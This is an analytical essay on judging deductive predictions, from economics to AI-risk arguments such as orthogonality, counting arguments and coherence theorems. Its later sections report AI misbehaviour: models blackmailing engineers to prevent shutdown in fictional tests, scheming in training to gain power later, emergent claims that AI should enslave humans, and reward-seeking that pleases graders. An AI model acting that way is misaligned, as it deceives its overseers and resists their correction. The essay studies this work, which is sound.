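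Rent control clearly reduced the supply of rental homes in San Francisco, while minimum wages have had only a small effect on jobs. The outcomes differed because San Francisco's landlords could profit by selling instead of renting. Many employers of low-paid workers had been paying less than those workers brought in, so they could pay more and still gain from keeping them. The same textbook reasoning gives a good prediction in one market and a poor one in the other, and nobody could have told which without knowing these facts. It follows that a city that banned conversions and redevelopment would probably lose fewer rental homes.

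### Five kinds of evidence

Phillips had almost a century of figures, yet his curve broke down soon after governments began to rely on it. For much of that century Britain was on the gold standard and prices had no lasting upward trend, so people had little reason to expect inflation. Expected inflation, the condition Friedman identified, had hardly varied, and a longer run of the same data would not have helped. The English parish registers would have misled a reader of Malthus in the same way. Another weakness of long time series is that each country has only one history, in which several things usually change at once. They are still indispensable for studying anything that takes decades, such as the fall in family size.

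A quicker method is to measure the assumed fact directly. Ostrom could check whether herdsmen talked to one another, and economists can count the firms competing for workers in a town. If the assumption is false, the argument doesn't apply there. Measurement alone can't show that the condition matters, though, since herdsmen might talk every day and ruin the pasture anyway. It is also harder when the assumption is about what people believe. Economists now use surveys to study what inflation people expect, how much they disagree and how often they change their minds, but Mankiw and Reis report no consensus on which theory of expectations fits best.

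Some assumed facts can't be measured. Economists, for example, infer the natural rate of unemployment largely from inflation. When American unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019 and inflation stayed near 2%, many of them concluded that the natural rate was lower than they had thought. They may have been right, but if they revise the natural rate every time inflation fails to rise, no combination of inflation and unemployment can count against the theory that inflation rises when unemployment falls below that rate.

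Experiments show whether a condition matters, because the researcher changes it and holds the rest constant. When Ostrom and her colleagues let some groups talk, or Fehr and Gächter let players fine one another, the cause of the change in behaviour was obvious. The method works only for conditions that a researcher can create, usually for an hour or two and with small sums of money. Researchers cannot, for example, assign inflation rates to countries at random. Experiments also cannot show how common a condition is outside the laboratory.

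A natural experiment involves real employers, landlords and money, but the researcher can't choose the change being studied. New Jersey's minimum wage rose by 80 cents an hour, which gave no information about a rise of five dollars. A natural experiment also needs a comparison group that the change didn't reach. This is a serious limitation for large effects, because they tend to spread, as the rise in San Francisco's rents did.

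Comparisons across cultures and institutions can reveal conditions that everyone in the researcher's own society happens to meet, as Henrich's work with the Machiguenga did. But societies differ in hundreds of ways, and the later study covered only 15 societies, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

The most convincing cases combine methods with different weaknesses. Ostrom's villages might have been unusual and her laboratory groups were artificial, but it is unlikely that both led her to the same error. Friedman's case depends more on one kind of evidence, although Britain and several other countries also had high inflation and rising unemployment in the 1970s.

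### Whether such predictions usually fail

Some critics of the arguments about AI risk think the type of argument is enough to discredit them. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October, Arepo (2026) wrote that instrumental convergence belongs to a class of "pre-empirical categorical predictions with a very low success rate". Arepo disclaims expertise and calls the essay's generalisations about the field educated guesses. Arepo also objects to the vagueness of the definition and to people's use of the idea to explain this year's attack by AI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and these objections don't depend on the success rate.

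If nine in ten predictions of this type had failed, that would be a good reason to start out doubtful about the next one. But to know the rate, someone would have to list such predictions without regard to how they turned out and score them by a fixed rule, and both steps are difficult.

Of the six social-science deductions described so far, four failed and two held. That success rate of one in three means nothing, because the cases were chosen for their outcomes, and it also depends on how each prediction is worded. "People will not pay for what they can enjoy for free" is false, but "groups will provide less of it than would be best for them" is true nearly everywhere. Similarly, Hardin was largely right about unmanaged fisheries, Malthus about the centuries before he wrote, and the critics of minimum wages about employers who compete hard for staff. With the narrower wording, all six deductions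 held. One in three is too harsh a score, but six out of six is too generous, because people narrowed several of these claims only after seeing the evidence.

Categorical predictions are also almost bound to have a low success rate, because a single exception refutes an unconditional prediction. Omohundro's 2008 paper on instrumental convergence fits this category badly, because it described tendencies that would be present unless designers counteracted them. If someone repeats the idea without that condition, a single exception would refute it.

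People remember spectacular failures, so the forecasts that come to mind are a poor substitute for a full list. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares forecasts of AI catastrophe with two books about population growth: Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation. It doesn't attempt to count such forecasts. It also includes warnings about climate change, which fit poorly in a list of failures. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated from the physics of heat that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C, long before anyone had detected such warming. His figure was too high, since the best current estimate is about 3 °C, but his deduction was sound.

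Recht also complains that AI forecasts are really the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. If so, that is a reason to expect some of the forecasts to come true.

Even a famous failure may not have been meant as a prediction. In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published an equation in which the human population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date has passed without incident, but Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed it and expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. Other warnings fail to come true because people heed them, as when a government limits catches and the fish recover. Successes, meanwhile, are easy to overlook. Students learn Friedman's argument as ordinary macroeconomics, and few think of it as a forecast that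 came true. These cases suggest that impressions understate the success rate, though nobody knows by how much.

### Tested abstractions and single big ideas

We can judge an argument without direct evidence by classifying its type, or by asking how well its parts have worked elsewhere. In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a self-improving AI might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with human brains, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought those jumps had too little in common with AI to be useful.

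Hanson replied that he was using abstractions. Every prediction ignores most of the facts about a case, and succeeds if those facts don't matter. His own abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them on other systems over decades. He thought such testing was a matter of degree, and that people should be less confident in an idea the further they take it from the cases on which others have tested it.

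Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered that someone first has to decide which things belong together. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that it killed other people who drank it, or by knowing how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, even without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky argued that putting brains, farms, factories and self-improving software in one class already assumes that the same causes are at work in all of them. He later called the resulting disputes "reference class tennis" because the possible classes are endless and everyone picks a different one. Hanson quotes the phrase in *Foom Debate, Again*.

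That objection applies equally to Arepo's class of failed predictions. But Yudkowsky's example also supports Hanson. The chemist can be confident about hemlock only because chemists have tested their ideas on many other molecules. A causal argument about self-improving AI has far less testing to support it.

Economics gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Friedman's argument and the one about rent control both used well-tested ideas, that people care about what their money will buy and that sellers look for a better price. Hardin's argument also used a well-tested idea, self-interest, which explains a good deal about how people behave in markets. It explained much less in an Alpine village, where neighbours could talk and impose fines. Hanson's advice to trust an idea less the further it is from the cases where it was tested would have helped there, but only a causal account like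 the one Yudkowsky wanted could have identified talking as the difference that mattered.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the people who make such arguments. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they believed. Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily "foxes". The foxes' probabilities were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, where they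 knew enough to explain away anything that didn't fit.

Tetlock's results are a reason to distrust the confidence of anyone who derives the future of AI from a single principle, whether the conclusion is alarming or reassuring. They don't show that any particular principle is false. His averages describe forecasters rather than principles, and most of his questions were about familiar kinds of events over the next few years. Hedgehogs, the forecasters who reasoned from one big idea, also had occasional spectacular successes, along with many false alarms.

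Friedman had both. In 1983 and 1984 he warned that high inflation was about to return because the money supply was growing fast, but inflation stayed near 4%. His forecast depended on a fairly steady relationship between the amount of money and total spending, and that relationship broke down in the 1980s.

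## What the orthogonality thesis shows and what it assumes

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't forecast which ones people will build. Events therefore can't prove it wrong as they did Friedman's warning about inflation in the 1980s, which had clearly failed within a few years. Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

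Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this definition, a strange goal is not evidence of low intelligence. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for instance by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

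The orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong (2013) conceded in *General purpose intelligence*. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of matter to write down or twenty years to look up. Armstrong set such cases aside and defended a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is not too complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

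The argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions will earn it the most reward. AIXI works the same way whatever the reward is for, so there is an ideal agent for every goal that someone can measure. No real computer could run AIXI, but an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources could work out the best design that the laws of physics allow for a machine with the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals there is no such design, and that a society could spend a million years trying to build a clever machine with one of those goals and be bound to fail.

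That is hard to believe, and Armstrong's argument is good. But it is about what a determined builder could do, and hardly anybody is trying to build a paperclip maximiser.

### Possible minds and likely ones

People use the thesis to support three different claims: that a very capable AI system with bad goals is possible, that the systems people build will probably have bad goals, and that capability gives no protection against bad goals. If 30% of weak systems but only 2% of strong ones had bad goals, capable systems with bad goals would be possible but rare, and capability would give considerable protection against bad goals.

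Armstrong's argument supports only the claim about possibility. That claim implies that intelligence can't guarantee good goals, but intelligence could still make them more likely.

Bostrom and Armstrong, the thesis's main defenders, both acknowledged that it implies little about real systems. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong expected the first AI developers to use particular methods with particular goals in mind, and thought its relevance to them was "mainly limited to a warning" not to rely on intelligence alone.

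The warning was aimed at people who believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Armstrong's example was András Kornai, who relied on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent must, to be consistent, respect other agents' freedom and well-being. Yudkowsky had once believed something similar, and for that reason had thought work on AI safety unimportant. Defenders of the thesis say that its purpose was to refute this view, and that a possible counterexample is enough to do so.

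They are probably right about the history, but people have since made much stronger claims. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describing the scenario that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made famous, says that the system's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Getting from the thesis to a claim like that requires a further premise about how systems acquire their goals. The selection premise, as this report calls it, is that the process that produces capable AI systems has a substantial chance of giving them bad goals.

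The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that people often make an assumption like this without noticing, because they picture engineers building an intelligent system and then giving it a goal. Some programs do work this way, such as a simple chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If someone reverses the sign of every score, the program will play just as skilfully to lose. But in most machine learning, the same training produces both the system's abilities and whatever goals it has. Garfinkel also pointed out that almost all the ways of putting car parts together leave out the steering wheel, but we can't conclude from this that the cars on sale lack one.

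There is some evidence that training can combine skill with a very wide range of targets. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Engineers can use it to make a system excel at earning almost any reward, including a badly specified one. For example, systems that play video games have learned to collect points endlessly by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

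Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A reward for counting sand would probably not teach a system much law or chemistry. If broad abilities require a demanding goal, that rules out some of the stranger goals but leaves many bad ones, such as making money by any means available.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the argument that AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it, in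 virtually every domain. In the second, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. On their view, the argument fails for the same reason as "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark", where "light" changes its meaning.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find orthogonality doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a mind better than ours at everything should be able to do the same.

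They can't see why the system would be dangerous if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A program that plays superhuman Go has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win once somebody switches it off. But they argue that a system able to think outside the game about bribery should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters, because they see no principled reason for its thinking to stop before that question.

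Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Bribery and off-switches are relevant to a Go-playing system because they affect whether it wins. The system can also consider the idea that killing people is bad, but it will reject it because its only standard of badness is losing at Go. If it considers whether another goal would be better, it can judge only by its present goal, and by that standard changing the goal is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for a few exceptions, as when a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximiser to take up nature conservation, threatening to destroy every paperclip if it refuses and promising it a mountain of them if it obeys.

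Dung makes the point more simply by distinguishing knowing the answers to moral questions from caring about them. For example, a superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips.

This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths and nobody could know them without wanting to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that sincere moral judgements motivate by themselves. Häggström leaves the matter unsettled. Dung answers that the view about motivation is a rule for deciding what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, those who accept the rule will conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it will still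 have killed everyone.

I think these replies refute the charge of ambiguity, because the danger requires only a system that plans well across many domains, and the thesis is about that ability.

But they also narrow the claim. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until something worthier turns up". This answer makes it true by definition that a final goal survives this kind of reflection. In Musgrave's terms, a claim about all very intelligent systems has become a claim about a particular domain, the systems with a fixed final goal. It doesn't establish how many real systems have such a goal, and Häggström grants that humans may not.

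Capability could also make bad goals less likely without ruling them out. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cited evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, brilliant but callous minds would be possible, but training would seldom produce them. Dung replies that this again confuses moral ability with moral motivation. His objection is fair if Railton's claim is only about noticing moral considerations. If Railton also means acting on them, he is making a claim about what learning tends to produce, which only evidence about learning can settle.

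### Counting possible goals

Some people defend the selection premise by counting possible goals. They argue that most of these goals would be bad for humanity if a powerful system pursued them, so a trained system probably has a bad one, just as a lottery ticket is probably a losing one.

Carlsmith examined a more careful version of the argument in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. According to this version, a system that behaves well for any other reason needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now will help it get what it wants. There are therefore "more" schemers that would do well in training, so other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version, which says that training could produce a schemer in so many ways that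 the possibility deserves to be taken seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and researchers had trained a neural network to add using 992 of those pairs. The number of ways to assign answers to the remaining pairs has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways are nonsense. If training picked one at random, the network would get practically every new sum wrong. But such networks learn to add pairs they have never seen.

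A network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do no better than chance on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding them for failing on new examples. Ordinary training passed close to bad networks like these but ended at one that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one describes the possibilities. For example, if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 cm if every length is equally likely, but only one in eight does if every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely. Nothing in the rule favours length over volume. The theorems about power-seeking that assume random goals have the same problem.

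Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and others replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, which are more like programs than like lists of answers, and many programs can give the same answers. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 20 bits to write down leaves 80 bits free to be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow it. A rule that takes 60 bits leaves only 40 free, so 2⁴⁰ programs follow it. The simpler rule has about a trillion times as many programs. In general, each extra bit that a rule needs halves its share:

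weight of a rule ∝ 2^(−length in bits).

Addition is a much shorter rule than a list of random answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, and the parody doesn't refute it. Anyone who wants to predict a system's goals, including people who expect good ones, also has to use some weighting. Defenders of the counting argument say that human-friendly goals are a small minority on every reasonable weighting they can think of.

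But once the possibilities have different weights, the conclusion depends mostly on those weights and little on how many possibilities there are. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a guess close to 60% is very likely to be right, even though almost all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour schemers either. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes more computation than being honest.

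A video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some support to both camps. They trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. This goal was wrong but understandable, and moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct it.

A capable schemer would be harder to correct because it would pass every test it recognised as one, including by collecting the coin wherever the researchers put it. A network that can't add, by contrast, fails its first addition test. The problem arises only above a threshold of capability, in systems that understand their situation and can plan beyond their training.

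The counting argument therefore doesn't establish the selection premise, though the premise may be true for other reasons. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. That confidence would require strong evidence that training favours honest systems, which their essay only sketches.

### Which goals training produces

The weighting is partly an empirical matter, and researchers have begun to study it by changing a system's training and observing how it behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost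 none.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the controls, where models were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks. It also describes evidence that the effect is caused by features inside the models that correspond to personas. Soligo and colleagues found that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the model than a narrow bad habit.

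These results count against the idea that an AI's goals are a random draw from all possible goals. None of the models adopted an arbitrary goal such as counting sand. They behaved like villains, who are common in the human writing that language models learn from. But the results also support the selection premise to some extent, because a little bad data had wide effects that nobody had asked for, and developers may include such data by accident. The 20% figure does not measure how often that happens. Minder and colleagues object that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and they recommend mixing in harmless data.

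Training on good behaviour can also improve a model's behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Earlier tests had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models had blackmailed engineers to prevent a shutdown. Training Claude on similar dilemmas improved its scores on the test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training it on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds.

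Developers can therefore influence which goals training selects, and the method they use matters a good deal. The failure of the direct method is also a reason for caution about tests of a model's goals, since a model can learn to pass such a test without changing much elsewhere.

In the game with the coin, the training data fitted two goals equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar with values in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual training in good behaviour, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given different specifications could end up with different values even when their later training was identical. So the counting argument is right that the same training can fit several goals, but in this case the specifications the researchers supplied determined which ones the models learned.

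Reinforcement learning could also push a model towards a goal that nobody chose. If a grader rewards answers that look helpful, a model whose goal is to help its users will earn reward, but so will one whose only goal is to please the grader. The second model will earn more whenever a bad answer looks better than a good one. Training would then strengthen the goal of pleasing the grader, much as the video game systems learned to collect points by moving in circles.

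Varied training might make this worse, because pleasing the grader is rewarded in every environment, while a trick that works in only one is not. The variety that helps to make systems widely capable could therefore also make them more inclined to seek reward, which is the opposite of the protection that Railton's suggestion would imply. But this deduction also depends on a condition, namely how often what pleases the grader differs from what helps the user. If graders are good at recognising when a system does what the user wants, that behaviour is also rewarded in many environments.

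The direct training raised Claude's test scores but did not improve its results in the audits. This is evidence against the view that developers can simply choose a system's goals, and weaker evidence that the system's goals are bad. A model that behaves well only in situations like those in its training may pursue a different goal in other situations, or it may have no goal that carries over from one situation to the next.

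## The assumption that AI systems pursue goals coherently

If a model has no goal that carries over from one situation to the next, most arguments about AI risk don't apply to it. They usually treat an advanced AI as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Suppose a delivery agent scores a parcel that arrives on time at 10, a late one at 6 and a lost one at 0. A fast courier that delivers 70% of parcels on time and loses the rest is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. A slow courier that delivers every parcel late is worth 6, so the agent picks the fast courier, and anyone who knows its scores and probabilities can predict this choice.

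A system that tends to produce an outcome differs greatly from one that always acts to make that outcome more likely. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees, but it does almost none of the things that could make that outcome more certain. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a maximiser with the same goal might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. It would also come into conflict with other agents over resources. For example, one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube could settle on red cubes, but either might run short of energy, so each has a reason to take it from the other.

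### Money pumps

The best-known argument for expecting maximisers begins with an agent that is not a maximiser because its preferences are circular. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with A, then pays $1 to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. It now has the supplier it started with and $3 less. A broker can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent runs out of money.

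Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent whose preferences do not cause it avoidable losses must act as an expected utility maximiser. On this argument, capable agents will end up coherent because developers, competitors or the system itself will notice such losses and remove the preferences that cause them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Transitivity rules out preference cycles like the purchasing agent's. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers it when both options carry the same chance of yielding Z instead. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would not accept any risk of them, however small, in exchange for something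 better. If breaking any of these axioms exposed an agent to a sure loss, an agent that avoided sure losses would have to act as if it were maximising expected utility.

### What the theorems leave out

For about fifteen years, people working on AI safety wrote that "coherence theorems" had proved this assumption. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none did. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Theorems about "Dutch books", which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity from the start. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated the missing theorem more precisely and offered a proof that it is false in general.

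Thornley's objection is mainly about completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single scale can represent their preferences.

A money pump for this person takes two trades. They trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. They have lost a dollar, although in neither trade did they accept something they considered worse than what they gave up. They can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg without it and keep the album. Following this rule never requires them to act against a preference, provided their preferences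 contain no cycles and they know which trades are coming and can plan for them.

The rule doesn't help the purchasing agent, because its preferences form a cycle, so there is still some pressure against cycles. But an agent with preferential gaps can be safe from every money pump for completeness without a single scale of value. Thornley thinks this could help designers, because a useful agent with complete preferences will often care whether someone presses its off switch. Allowing gaps gives them more room to build a useful agent that doesn't care.

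### Whether exploitation matters in practice

The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that a capable system might not bother to make itself unexploitable. A cycle in an agent's preferences harms the agent only if someone notices the cycle, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. People usually exploit each other by lying, knowing more or threatening violence, and a perfect maximiser is vulnerable to all of these. Acting consistently across every possible choice also takes an enormous amount of computation, which the system could put to better use, such as understanding the stock market.

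A company board can have inconsistent preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. On a board of three, two directors may prefer X to Y, a different pair Y to Z, and the remaining pair Z to X, so the majority votes form a cycle. Boards have decided by majority vote for generations in fiercely competitive markets.

An agent that tries to become coherent may not succeed. Grace imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular. Grace expects such attempts to fail less often than they succeed, but nobody has measured how often either happens.

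A proof that advanced AI will maximise expected utility would predict very little by itself, because someone who is free to choose the utility function can describe any behaviour as maximising it. For example, a purchasing agent that spends $3 to have C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday is a perfect maximiser if it values that sequence and considers $3 a fair price. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that utility can depend on an agent's actions and on the whole history of events, as well as on how things turn out. A trading system could care about whether it deceived anyone to make money, as well as about the final sum.

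The claim that capable agents are maximisers is therefore trivial if any utility function is allowed, since even a rock would then count as a maximiser. If utility must depend only on future outcomes, the claim implies a great deal about what an agent will do, but it needs another premise, because no theorem shows that capable systems will have utility functions of this kind. Bales concludes more modestly that development will push systems towards avoiding the kinds of exploitation they are likely to meet. This is a tendency in Mill's sense, and its strength is unknown.

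### Long tasks and goals

Another argument for goal-directedness starts from what a system must do to finish a large project, rather than from theorems about preferences. *The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that such a system has to foresee obstacles, change its plans when something goes wrong and keep going. MIRI holds that doing this over a long period is essentially the same as having a goal, whether or not the system has any desires. The chess program Stockfish will abandon any plan that stops working, but it keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. A system like that would treat a person who gets in its way as another obstacle.

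Companies want systems that can complete long tasks, and they have made rapid progress. The evaluator METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

Grace lists three reasons to expect goal-directed systems: they are economically valuable, training may produce them unintentionally, and coherence arguments suggest that a slightly goal-directed system will become more so. But she doubts that all three concern the same property. A collection of if–then rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier. Such a system would not improve itself unless one of its rules happened to make it do so. Economic incentives can also favour less goal-directed systems.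 Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways, and if maximisers tend to cause expensive side effects, their customers will want something less extreme.

A critic on LessWrong calls the step from long tasks to dangerous goals "diagnostic dilution." The error is to replace a specific fact with a vaguer one that follows from it, and then to reason only from the vaguer fact. For example, Bob is a vet, so he can prescribe medicines. Most people who can prescribe medicines can prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic to patients, but concluding that Bob probably can too ignores the fact that he is a vet.

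The critic applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums. Such an AI pursues goals in some sense, and goal-directed agents in general, according to instrumental convergence, would eliminate anyone who threatened their plans. But people can picture a stadium being built from start to finish without the builder eliminating anyone. Let X be "builds stadiums", Y "pursues goals" and A "eliminates threats". Since every X is also a Y,

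P(A | Y) = P(A | X) × P(X | Y) + P(A | Y, not X) × P(not X | Y).

Suppose 99% of goal-directed agents would eliminate threats. If stadium builders are only 1% of those agents, it may be that no stadium builder would. If they are half, at least 98% of stadium builders would.

Defenders of MIRI's argument replied that systems that complete long tasks are the most typical goal-directed agents. They also objected that the stadium example is too easy because the project ends, whereas an AI told to run the stadium as profitably as possible forever would have much more use for power. The critic answered that this describes an AI with a certain goal, whereas the original premise was only that the AI successfully completes a certain task.

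The critic is right that the argument lacks a premise, some reason to think that learning to complete long tasks gives a system the other features of an ideal goal-directed agent. The critic thinks a developer might instead combine many narrow systems or train one in a detailed simulation, and could observe most of the relevant behaviour beforehand either way. That is plausible for building a stadium, but less plausible for work that nobody can simulate or that other people are trying to make fail, an exception the critic accepts.

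### The single narrow goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar complaint from experience in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that the usual argument for power-seeking contains hidden assumptions, including the important one that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". According to Amodei, models instead acquire many humanlike motivations and personas from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. That training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

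Some readers objected that this describes only current models. They argued that models don't yet seek power because they are not yet very powerful, and that a system that never developed such tendencies would not be capable enough for the hardest jobs. They added that even if someone built a safe system, someone else could build a stronger one without that restraint. A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. Training might lead it to search for whatever makes finished software most likely, and taking over the world would be one option. Or training might give it the habits of a good programmer, in which case it could understand an argument for taking over the world without being inclined to act on it.

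A participant in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected that the single goal is a carefully argued conclusion and not a hidden assumption. An agent may value many things, but if the value of each levels off at a different rate, nearly all its resources will eventually go to whichever levels off most slowly. For example, suppose an AI values gardens and statues and scores a world at

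2 − 1/x − 1/y²,

where x is the land it gives to gardens and y the land it gives to statues. With 4 hectares, it does best by giving each 2. With 2.02 million hectares, it gives 2 million to gardens, or 99%.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks complicated values make a maximiser safe. But the calculation assumes that the AI is maximising something, which Amodei also doubts. His position is less reassuring than the complaint about hidden assumptions suggests. He accepts that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, and argues that some of their strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive even if no general principle makes it inevitable.

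### Measurements of coherence

Amodei's description can be compared with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that outputs 13 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, since its answers average 10, but its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

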